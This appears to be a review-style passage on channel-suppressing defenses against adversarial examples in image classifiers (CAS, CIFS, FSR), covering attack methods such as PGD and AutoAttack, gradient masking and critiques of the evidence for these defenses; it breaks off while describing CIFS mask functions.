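# Defenses that suppress or recalibrate non-robust channels, and how they fared under adaptive attack

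## Adversarial examples, channels and how robustness is tested

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A convolutional network processes an image through many parallel signals called channels. One family of defenses scores these channels, or single activations within them, for importance or robustness, then shrinks or corrects the suspect ones before the network computes its prediction. The best known are Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) and Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS), both from 2021, and Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), from 2023. Each paper reports that networks withstand attacks better with its module than without it.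 The strength of this evidence depends on the attack, the baseline and when training stopped.

### Perturbations, channels and features

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$, and $x+\delta$ counts as an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong while $\delta$ stays within an agreed limit. The usual limit caps the change to each pixel value separately:

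$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \tfrac{8}{255}.$$

Pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each by at most eight levels, or about 3 percent of the range. An image in CIFAR-10, the standard test collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack within the limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real-world threats poorly, but defend them as well defined and add that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

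Inside the network, a convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, high where its pattern occurs and low elsewhere, and that grid is one channel. ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, has 512 channels in its last block. Global average pooling then replaces each grid $A_k$, of height $H$ and width $W$, with its mean, and a linear layer turns the 512 means into one score, or logit, per class $c$:

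$$a_k(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j), \qquad z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, a_k(x).$$

If a defense multiplies channel $k$ by 0.2 at this point, the channel's contribution to every class score shrinks to a fifth.

Whether that helps depends on what the channel carries. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the vocabulary that most of this literature borrows. A feature, in their sense, is any function $f$ from images to real numbers; for a deep network they take the features to be the activations in the penultimate layer, which here means the pooled channels $a_k$. They work with two classes, $y \in \{-1,+1\}$, and scale each feature to mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

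$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

The infimum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses a separate perturbation for every image, which makes robustness a worst-case property. Suppose a channel has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, and the limit lets an attacker push its value by 0.8 in either direction. Random noise that pushes up as often as down leaves the average at 0.6, but an attacker always pushes against the label, so the average drops to −0.2. Any single attack gives only an upper bound on the second quantity, since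 a better attack might push the value lower. Testing with one attack can therefore show that a channel is non-robust, but not that it is robust. An attack on the classifier is also designed to change the class scores, and may leave a fragile channel alone because other channels were easier to exploit.

Ilyas and colleagues backed the definitions with two experiments. They built a training set that kept only the features used by an already robust network, and ordinary training on it produced a network with good robust accuracy. They also perturbed images toward a wrong class and relabeled them with that class, so every label looked wrong to a human. A network trained on these images still did well on the original test set, so the perturbations must have carried real predictive information. Ilyas and colleagues do not rule out other sources of adversarial examples, and they cite a construction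 by Nakkiran that exploits no non-robust features.

### Adversarial training and its moving baseline

CAS, CIFS and FSR all come on top of adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

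The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation with the highest loss $L$, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice $L$ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest attack. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, this training already discourages a network from relying on non-robust features, so a channel module has to add something beyond what the training achieves alone.

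Two variants recur as baselines. TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, starts from an exact decomposition: robust error equals natural error, the mistakes on clean images, plus boundary error, the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within reach of its decision boundary. MART, from Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, gives extra weight to training images that the network already gets wrong when clean. With $p(x)$ for the predicted probabilities, $\hat{x}$ for the attacked image, CE for cross-entropy and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, the losses are

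$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} = \text{CE}(p(x),y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}} = \text{BCE}(p(\hat{x}),y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\hat{x})\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

BCE is cross-entropy with an added term that penalizes a high probability on the best wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ is large when the network gives the true class a low probability on the clean image. Wang and colleagues arrived at this factor by experiment. Final robustness fell sharply when they left the misclassified 13 percent of training images unperturbed, but barely changed when they did the same to an equal number of correctly classified images.

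Much of the apparent progress over plain adversarial training turned out to depend on when training was stopped. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks become less robust if they are trained too long. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 56.8 percent robust accuracy shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but ended at 48.6 percent, although the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They named this effect robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried, and with TRADES as well. When they used the best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) instead of the last, plain adversarial training scored 57.7 percent under a 20-step attack. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6 percent with the same attack and architecture.

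So the choice of checkpoint can change a result by eight points, which is enough to create or hide the advantage of a new module. Comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last is close to meaningless. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test images is also slightly improper, though the harm seems small. When Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images instead, they got 53.1 percent on a ResNet-18 variant, against 53.3 percent for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Other settings differ between baselines too. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* points out that the TRADES code and that of Rice and colleagues differ in weight decay, in the attack's random starting points and in the batch-normalization mode used while crafting the attack.

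### The standard attacks

The simplest attack takes one step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible perturbation, and thousands of tiny changes would add up to a large one. Real losses curve. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result back into the allowed set, an operation written $\Pi$:

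$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

PGD-20 takes 20 such steps, usually from a random start. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on loss gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

The conjecture leaves room for trouble with the loss itself. When the network gives the true class a probability close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, and computer arithmetic may round it to exactly zero. Anyone can bring this about by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes no prediction. One remedy is to attack the margin between the true class and the best wrong class, as the "C&W" attack does in most papers on channel defenses:

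$$\text{CW}(x,y) = -z_y + \max_{i\ne y} z_i.$$

The name comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, whose attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Later attacks with this name keep the margin loss but optimize it with PGD. The original attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

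Query-based attacks do not use gradients. The attacker submits altered images, reads the class scores (in some versions only the winning label) and keeps the changes that help. These attacks generally need many more tries than gradient-based ones. A transfer attack crafts the perturbation on a similar model and then applies it to the defended network.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined several of these ideas into AutoAttack, now a standard test. It has four parts:

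- APGD-CE is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls, after which the search resumes from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search toward each of nine wrong classes. Its loss, the difference of logits ratio, divides a margin by another difference between logits, so that multiplying all logits by a constant has no effect.
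- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack is a query-based random search with a budget of 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Across 49 published models without random components, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, and by more than 10 points in 13 cases. One CIFAR-10 model shows how much the choice of loss matters, since it kept 79.67 percent accuracy under APGD-CE but 41.16 percent under targeted APGD-DLR. Croce and Hein offer the ensemble as a minimal test for new defenses. It runs the same procedure on every network and has no step that looks for a particular module's weak point.

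### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

A network can score well on a robustness test because adversarial examples are rare near its inputs, or because its gradients lead the attacker away from them. The latter is called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training was also among the nine, and its claimed robustness held up.

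Their paper lists the symptoms, most of which are cases of a weaker attack beating a stronger one. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a query-based attack should not beat one with full access to the network, since full access includes everything the queries reveal. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradients missed. Raising the perturbation limit should make the attack succeed more often, and with no limit it should succeed on every image. At $\epsilon=0.5$ on a 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so accuracy well above chance at that limit means that the attack has failed, however good the defense is.

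Croce and Hein found that a network by Xiao and colleagues, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, was much less robust than reported. Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4 percent robust accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32.34 percent under the better of the two APGD attacks and to 20.44 percent under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. FAB found no adversarial examples.

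Another supposed symptom, that extra steps do not help the attacker, is harder to interpret. Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising, and they treat that plateau as a sign that the attack has converged. Yet Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD often levels off at a lower loss than APGD reaches on the same network. A plateau is therefore equally consistent with a robust network and a stuck attack, and only a different kind of attack can distinguish them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes another warning sign, a large gap between reasonable one-step attacks and multi-step ones, on the grounds that the gradient at the starting image then gives little useful direction. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that researchers had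 begun to treat the five original symptoms as a sufficient test, although some masked networks show none of them.

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of one defense and targets its weak points. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one fundamentally flawed, but including one doesn't guarantee that the evaluation is sound. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used known tools to get past all thirteen published defenses it examined, nearly all of which their own authors had tested with adaptive attacks. The paper's attacks were simpler than those earlier ones, often because they targeted the one or two components on which the whole defense depended. It also found that many defenses combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

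That last result is directly relevant to CAS, CIFS and FSR, which add a component to adversarially trained networks and use its scores to weight each channel or activation. An attacker with full access can read those scores, differentiate through them and try to change them. Do the gains from rescaling channels hold against attackers who know about the rescaling?

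## What activation measurements show about channels under attack

The case for suppressing channels began with plots of how strongly each channel in a network responded to clean and attacked images. CAS and CIFS both compared these responses within the same network and found groups of channels that the attack activated. A defense built on such plots assumes that these channels help cause the misclassification, but they might only be an effect of it.

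### Magnitude and frequency

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10, each once on clean images and once adversarially. They compared the activations of the 512 pooled channels in the penultimate layer on clean test images and on PGD-20 versions of the same images. In the networks trained on clean images, the attack generally raised the activations. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between clean and attacked images, mainly by lowering the activations on the attacked ones.

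Their other measurement counts how often each channel is active. A channel counts as active when it exceeds 1 percent of the largest activation in the layer:

$$a_k > 0.01\,\max_j a_j .$$

Bai and colleagues counted how often test images of airplanes (class 0) activated each channel, and ranked the channels by their counts on clean images. In the network trained on clean images, the attack made the counts more even across channels. It activated channels that clean airplanes rarely activated and deactivated some that they often did. Adversarial training brought the counts for clean and attacked images close together, but attacked images still activated many of the channels ranked from about 350 to 500. Bai and colleagues call these channels redundant and non-robust, and they designed CAS to suppress them.

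The general shape stayed the same when they changed the threshold to 0.5 or 5 percent, and when they used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They also tested two existing copies of the deeper ResNet-152 on ImageNet, a much larger collection. For 5,900 dog images under a 30-step PGD attack with $\epsilon = 16/255$, the attacked images again activated the standard network's channels more evenly than the clean ones did. In the adversarially trained copy, the clean and attacked profiles were closer, but the attacked images still activated channels more often.

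An "active" channel may matter very little, though. A channel at 2 percent of the maximum counts the same as one at 100 percent, whatever its weight in the class scores. The threshold also scales with the strongest channel's activation. If an attack halves the maximum from 2.0 to 1.0, the threshold falls from 0.02 to 0.01, and a channel that stays at 0.015 changes from inactive to active. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing frequencies across networks for this reason.

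### Channels that count against the true class

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, ranked channels by their effect on the prediction instead. They define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class score with respect to the channel's activation. In the penultimate layer this is simply the weight in the final linear layer:

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k} = w_{c,k}.$$

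A channel is positively relevant to class $c$ if its weight for that class is positive, and negatively relevant otherwise. Yan and colleagues sorted the 512 channels by their weight for one class, then plotted each channel's average activation over all test images of that class, both clean and under PGD-20.

In a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, which had a robust accuracy of 0 percent, clean images mostly activated positively relevant channels and the attack amplified negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 46.6 percent and brought the activation profiles of clean and attacked images closer together, but around 150 negatively relevant channels, ranked from about 350 to 512, stayed much more active on attacked images. These ranks aren't comparable to the similar ones reported by Bai and colleagues, because one group sorted channels by frequency and the other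 by weight, in separately trained networks.

*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (Yan, 2022) reports that attacked images over-activate negatively relevant channels and under-activate positively relevant ones, and that adversarial training partly reverses both effects. Suppression can only address the over-activation, because shrinking some channels does not restore the evidence an attack has removed from others.

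Accuracy also varied widely between classes around the 46.6 percent average. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network kept 69.0 percent accuracy on automobiles, 25.5 percent on deer and 16.7 percent on cats. The most active channels tended to have the largest weights for automobiles, but for cats they ranked only between 26th and 125th by weight. Yan and colleagues inferred that aligning activation with relevance would help, and their CIFS network raised accuracy to 22.3 percent on cats and 28.8 percent on deer.

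This inference is weaker than it looks. It rests on a comparison of only two classes. More than four in five attacked cat images were misclassified, so their average activations mostly describe images that the network took for something else, and the errors could have caused the poor alignment rather than resulted from it. Yan and colleagues also point out that cats share features with dogs, another of the ten classes. That overlap alone could make cats easy to attack and keep their strongest channels from being specific to them.

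### From the plots to a defense

Some of the pattern follows from arithmetic. To change the prediction from the true class $y$ to a wrong class $j$, an attack has to make this margin negative:

$$z_y - z_j = (b_y-b_j) + \sum_k (w_{y,k}-w_{j,k})\,a_k .$$

The weights are fixed, so the attack must lower channels that favor $y$ over $j$, raise channels that favor $j$ over $y$, or both. Any successful attack will therefore tend to produce a pattern like the one in Yan and colleagues' plots, even in a network where every channel is equally easy to manipulate. The plots are more informative about the effect of adversarial training, which closes the gap in some channels and leaves it wide in others.

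The word "redundant" is also doubtful. A channel that rarely responds to airplanes may be essential for recognizing birds. When an attack makes the model classify an airplane as a bird, the bird channels should become more active, and a plot of airplanes alone would make them look redundant. Bai and colleagues report the same pattern for other classes, but each class could have its own set of rarely used channels. Ilyas and colleagues define a non-robust feature as one that predicts the label on clean images but stops doing so under attack, and activation frequency within one class measures neither property.

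Even if the plots had shown the right channels, suppressing them might only divert the attack. Suppose the true class leads by 2.0, and an attack removes 1.5 by weakening positively relevant channels and another 1.5 by raising negatively relevant ones, so the margin falls to −1.0. A defense that completely blocked the second effect would restore the margin to 0.5, and the image would be classified correctly. An attacker who knew this would use the whole perturbation to weaken the positively relevant channels, and would succeed if that removed more than 2.0. Whether this is possible depends on the network, and can't be determined from plots of attacks on an undefended network.

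The choice of attack also matters. Both papers used PGD-20 for their CIFAR-10 plots. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared PGD with the one-step FGSM on a ResNet18 for ImageNet. They used sparse autoencoders to count active features instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The table gives the average number of active features, from the first layer to the last stage, over 100,000 images per condition.

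| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| layer1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| layer2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| layer3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| layer4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In the last stage, PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did, which fits the observation that attacks activate more of the network. FGSM barely changed the count there, but it activated more features than PGD in the first layer, so its effect is not just a weaker version of PGD's. A score tuned to the last-stage activations that PGD produces could therefore miss an attack that changes activations differently.

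Gorton and Lewis explain the extra features by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has channels, so the features overlap and interfere. An attacker can then nudge many small features that together produce a large error. Their causal evidence comes from toy networks, but in ResNet18 they could only show that adversarial training reduces a proxy for superposition. If they are right, a channel is a poor unit for a defense to score, because shrinking it weakens every feature it carries, including those that support the true class.

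### Channels in catastrophic overfitting

Attacks seem to work through a few channels in networks whose adversarial training has collapsed. Fast adversarial training saves time by using one-step attacks such as FGSM, but sometimes the network's accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, which is less gradual than robust overfitting.

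In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) linked catastrophic overfitting to the channels whose activations vary most. After overfitting, the network used these channels mainly to recognize one-step adversarial examples and used other channels to recognize clean images. When they zeroed the parameters of the highest-variance channels in a ResNet18 that had overfitted this way and continued training, the network quickly regained robustness.

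Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, object that channels carrying ordinary image information can also have high variance. They score each channel by the squared difference between its activations on the clean and attacked versions of an image, summed over the test set and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In a collapsed ResNet18, a few channels scored very high and most scored low, and the same channels stood out across different adversarial examples. Zeroing the channels that scored above 0.99 restored much of the accuracy on attacked images and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 helped further, but at 0.1 clean accuracy fell sharply. When equal numbers of channels were removed, choosing them by difference gave better accuracy on both clean and attacked images than choosing them by variance.

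The test was easy for the masked networks, however, because Zhao and colleagues crafted the adversarial examples against the original network, before masking, so the attack was not adapted to use the remaining channels. Their result shows that those particular perturbations worked through a few channels and left most of the other image information intact. It does not show how well the masked network would withstand an attack aimed at it.

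Zhao and colleagues went further than the CAS and CIFS plots by manipulating the differences during training. With a training limit of $12/255$, which normally caused the collapse, they penalized the differences at five places in the network, one at a time. The penalty prevented the collapse at only one of the five, and only when it was strong enough. Then, at $8/255$, where training was stable, they rewarded the network for enlarging the differences in selected channels and for classifying attacked images correctly without those channels. Doing this to the top 10 percent of channels caused the collapse. One percent was too few, and with 20 percent the training failed to converge.

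These experiments are good evidence that large activation differences in a few channels can cause catastrophic overfitting. They lend less support to CAS and CIFS, whose networks train on multi-step attacks. In stable training, Zhao and colleagues found that the differences approached zero in every channel they measured. This finding is compatible with the 150 over-activated channels, since a channel at 2 percent of the maximum passes the 1 percent threshold but adds almost nothing to a squared difference. But it suggests that stable networks lack the few dominant channels found in collapsed ones.

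*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) gives a later account of the same collapse, based on how similar classes are in the features that contribute to them. After catastrophic overfitting, its summary value for this similarity dropped sharply to 2.1 as robust accuracy fell to near zero. The paper concludes that the network had forgotten nearly all the features that several classes share, and links robust overfitting to the same kind of forgetting. This can be a problem for a defense that ranks channels by their value to one class, because a channel that also supports a rival class may be part of what makes the network robust.

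### Channels before and after retraining

CAS and CIFS each train a new network with the module in place, rather than switching off the plotted channels in an existing one, so channel 400 in the new network need not correspond to channel 400 in the old one. Yan and colleagues object that although the CAS plots show fewer active channels, Bai and colleagues never showed that the suppressed channels were the intended ones, so CAS may not have met its own goal. The plots rank channels by how often clean images activate them, so they don't show whether a channel supports or opposes the true class.

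The CIFS plots address part of this objection because they sort channels by weight. In one version of CIFS, the activations of the negatively relevant channels did become much smaller. In two other versions, the weights also changed, so that the network depended on a few channels and most of the others had weights near zero. The gain in these versions might therefore come from a change in how the network uses its channels, even if the module did not identify the original non-robust ones. Yan and colleagues concede that they have only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting channels improves robustness.

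A recent measurement gives more reason to suspect that training with a module creates the pattern. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted the distribution of average activation strengths in the last block of ResNet-18. Without their module, which rescales channels using a learned mask, the distributions for clean and attacked images were similar. In a network trained with the module, attacked images produced an extra peak at low activation strengths, even before the module rescaled anything. The module exploits this separation between clean and attacked images, and Gonçalves and colleagues suggest that the peak reflects the adversarial perturbation. A histogram pools all channels and could hide 150 weak ones, so this result doesn't refute the earlier plots.

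## How the defenses score and rescale channels

Yan and colleagues had labeled test images, so they could sort channels by their weight for the true class. A deployed defense has no labels and must estimate which channels to trust from the activations, which an attacker can change. CAS and CIFS use a small auxiliary classifier to predict the class, then favor the channels that matter for that prediction. FSR instead learns a function that scores channels without predicting a class, as does A3 (Activation Amplification and Attenuation), the 2026 module by Gonçalves and colleagues.

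At the end of a network, the scores also have to vary from image to image. Write $j$ for the channel index, since $k$ has another role in CIFS, and suppose a module multiplies channel $j$ by $m_j$ just before pooling and the final linear layer:

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_j w_{c,j}\, m_j\, a_j .$$

If $m_j$ were the same for every image, an ordinary network could compute the same function by using the weight $w_{c,j}m_j$ instead of $w_{c,j}$. A constant mask might still affect how training proceeds, but a module in this position expands what the finished network can compute only if its mask depends on the image.

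### CAS: one column of weights per class

The CAS module pools the channels of one layer and passes the means to an auxiliary classifier with a single linear layer:

$$q_c = \sum_j M_{j,c}\, a_j .$$

The matrix $M$ has one column of weights for each class, and Bai and colleagues use those weights as channel scores. The module multiplies each whole grid $A_j$ by its weight for one class and sends the result to the next layer:

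$$\tilde A_j = \begin{cases} M_{j,y}\,A_j & \text{in training,}\\ M_{j,\hat y}\,A_j & \text{at test time, with } \hat y = \arg\max_c q_c. \end{cases}$$

In training, then, the true class $y$ selects the column. At test time the auxiliary classifier's own prediction $\hat y$ takes its place.

In an example with invented numbers, three channels have pooled activations of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights are 1.2, 0.1 and 0.5 for airplane and 0.1, 1.3 and 0.4 for bird. The auxiliary logits are 1.46 for airplane and 1.04 for bird, so the module multiplies the channels by the airplane weights, giving 1.20, 0.06 and 0.20. If an attack shifts the activations to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, the logits become 1.25 and 1.41. The module then uses the bird weights, and the channels become 0.08, 1.17 and 0.16. The attack lowered the first channel's activation by a fifth, but the rescaled value that the next layer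 receives fell by more than nine tenths.

So CAS can strengthen an attack as well as weaken it, depending on whether the auxiliary classifier still predicts the correct class. The choice of column is also discrete, so small changes in the activations leave the mask unchanged until the top two auxiliary logits cross, and then every multiplier changes at once. The gradient of the final loss doesn't show where that crossing lies.

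After training, a CAS module has one mask for each class, or ten on CIFAR-10. Two airplane images get the same multipliers if the auxiliary classifier labels both correctly, even if an attack has distorted different channels in each. When the module follows the last block, the network amounts to ten linear classifiers on the same pooled channels, and the auxiliary classifier's prediction determines which one is used.

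The multipliers are learned numbers, and the formula does not restrict them to between 0 and 1. A multiplier above 1 amplifies its channel, and a negative one reverses the sign of activations that the preceding ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero) had made non-negative. "Suppressing" therefore describes the effect that Bai and colleagues hoped for and looked for in their frequency plots, rather than a guaranteed result of the operation.

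They train the network and the auxiliary classifiers together. With $S$ modules in the network, $p^s$ for the probabilities that the $s$-th auxiliary classifier outputs, and $\hat x$ for the attacked image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}(p(\hat x),y) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\text{CE}(p^s(\hat x),y).$$

The PGD attack that produces $\hat x$ maximizes this same sum, so it attacks both the auxiliary classifiers and the final prediction. The second term measures the auxiliary classifier's own error, which provides the gradient that the hard switch does not. Bai and colleagues describe $\beta$ as controlling the strength of suppression, but it does not appear in the mask. It affects suppression only indirectly, by setting how much the auxiliary classifier's accuracy counts in training. They set it to 2 for WideResNet-34-10, a wider and deeper relative of ResNet-18, and to 3 for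 VGG16.

For TRADES and MART, the auxiliary classifiers get a copy of whatever loss the main network has. The TRADES version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TRADES}} + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\text{CE}(p^s(x),y) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p^s(x)\,\|\,p^s(\hat x)\big)\Big].$$

The auxiliary weights come from training on attacked images, so they should shrink for channels that often lead to wrong predictions under attack. Robustness affects a CAS score only in this way. Because the score is a classification weight, a channel that an attacker can easily move may still have a large score if it separates the classes well enough on average.

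Because training uses the true label to choose the mask, the final layer always receives activations rescaled by the correct column during training. Each class has its own column, so the mask itself carries information about the label. If the columns for different classes gave large weights to entirely different channels, the final layer could infer the label from which channels are large, whatever the attack had done to the image, and would not learn to correct a wrong mask. At test time, a wrong guess by the auxiliary classifier would then give the activations the pattern of the wrong class. How much this happens in a real network depends on the weights it learns. Bai and colleagues observed that a module near the end of the network comes to make very similar predictions to the final layer, which they regard as reassuring.

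They put the module after the fourth and last block of ResNet-18, after the last two convolutional layers of WideResNet-34-10, and after the last three of VGG16. They argue that deep layers suit it because their activations are more closely tied to the class, while a linear classifier on shallow layers estimates importance poorly. In their tests, ResNet-18 performed worse with a module after the second block than with plain adversarial training.

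### CIFS: gradients of a probe network

CIFS keeps the auxiliary classifier, which Yan and colleagues call a probe network, but derives its scores from gradients and restricts the mask to non-negative values. The probe first makes a raw prediction. CIFS then computes how much each channel contributes to the leading classes, and a fixed function converts these contributions into the mask's multipliers.

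The natural way to measure a channel's contribution would be to differentiate the network's real output with respect to that channel. Let $F$ stand for all the layers after the module and $z$ for the activations that enter it. The module would compute the gradient $\nabla F(z)$, turn it into a mask $m$, and run the later layers again on the masked activations. The network's output would be

$$F\big(m \otimes z\big), \qquad m = \phi\big(\nabla F(z)\big),$$

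where $\phi$ is the function that makes the mask and $\otimes$ multiplies each channel by its own entry. To train this network, the optimizer has to differentiate the output with respect to the weights. The output already contains a first derivative, so second derivatives appear. With another CIFS module inside $F$, computing $\nabla F$ takes second derivatives to begin with, and training then needs third ones. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training less stable.

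The probe replaces $F$ with a much smaller network that contains no other module. In the last block, the probe is a single linear layer, whose gradient is just its weights. In the block before that, it is a two-layer network, because the classes are not yet linearly separable there. The mask in that block still depends on a gradient, but only through this very small network. As a result, CIFS adds little computing time. An epoch of adversarial training on ResNet-18 took 172 seconds instead of 166.

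The scores measure only how much the probe relies on each channel. The probe and the later layers learn to predict the same labels, but nothing in the loss makes them rely on the same channels. The probe may therefore ignore a channel that the later layers would have used.

To compute the scores, Yan and colleagues imagine adding a small constant $\delta_j$ to every position in channel $j$. The channel's relevance $g_j$ is the rate at which the sum of the probe's $k$ largest logits would change:

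$$g_j = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_j} \sum_{i \in T_k} p_i(\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0},$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's logit for class $i$ and $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ top classes. In training, the true class replaces the first of these and the others stay as they are.

Yan and colleagues chose $k=2$ for two reasons. First, under attack, the true class often ranks just below a wrong top prediction. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the true class ranked first for 46.6 percent of test images, in the top two for 71.7 percent, and in the top three for 81.6 percent, so $k=1$ would give more than half of the attacked images a mask built for the wrong class. Second, attacks tend to shift the prediction to a related class that shares features with the true one, so channels that support the wrong class in the top two often support the true class as well. A larger $k$ includes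 the true class more often but also adds more irrelevant classes, and $k=3$ did worse than $k=2$ in their tests.

CIFS with $k=2$ sums two logits to score channels, so it mostly favors channels that the two leading classes share and leaves the decision between those classes to the later layers. Suppose the top two classes are cat and dog, and consider three channels of a linear probe. The first has weights 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog, so its relevance is 1.5. The second has weights 0.9 and −0.9, so its relevance is 0. The third has weights −0.6 and −0.5, so its relevance is −1.1. Only the second channel separates cats from dogs to any great extent, yet its relevance falls between those of the other two.

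Unlike in CAS, an attack that makes the linear probe rank dog above cat does not change the mask, because the sum of the two logits stays the same. The attacker has to push the true class out of the top two before the module favors the wrong channels outright. The test-time score also differs from the relevance in the CIFS plots, which used the true class alone. A channel that opposes cat but supports dog even more strongly would have negative relevance in a plot of cats but positive relevance in the mask.

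A linear probe limits the variety of masks here too. Its gradient depends on the image only through which two classes score highest. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so the module in the last block has 45 possible masks at test time. The two-layer probe in the earlier block can produce different gradients for images with the same top two classes.

Yan and colleagues tried three functions for turning relevance into a multiplier:

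$$\text{sigmoid: } m_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_j}}, \qquad \text{softplus: } m_j = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha g_j}\big), \qquad \text{softmax: } m_j = \frac{e^{g_j/T}}{\sum_i e^{g_i/T}} .$$

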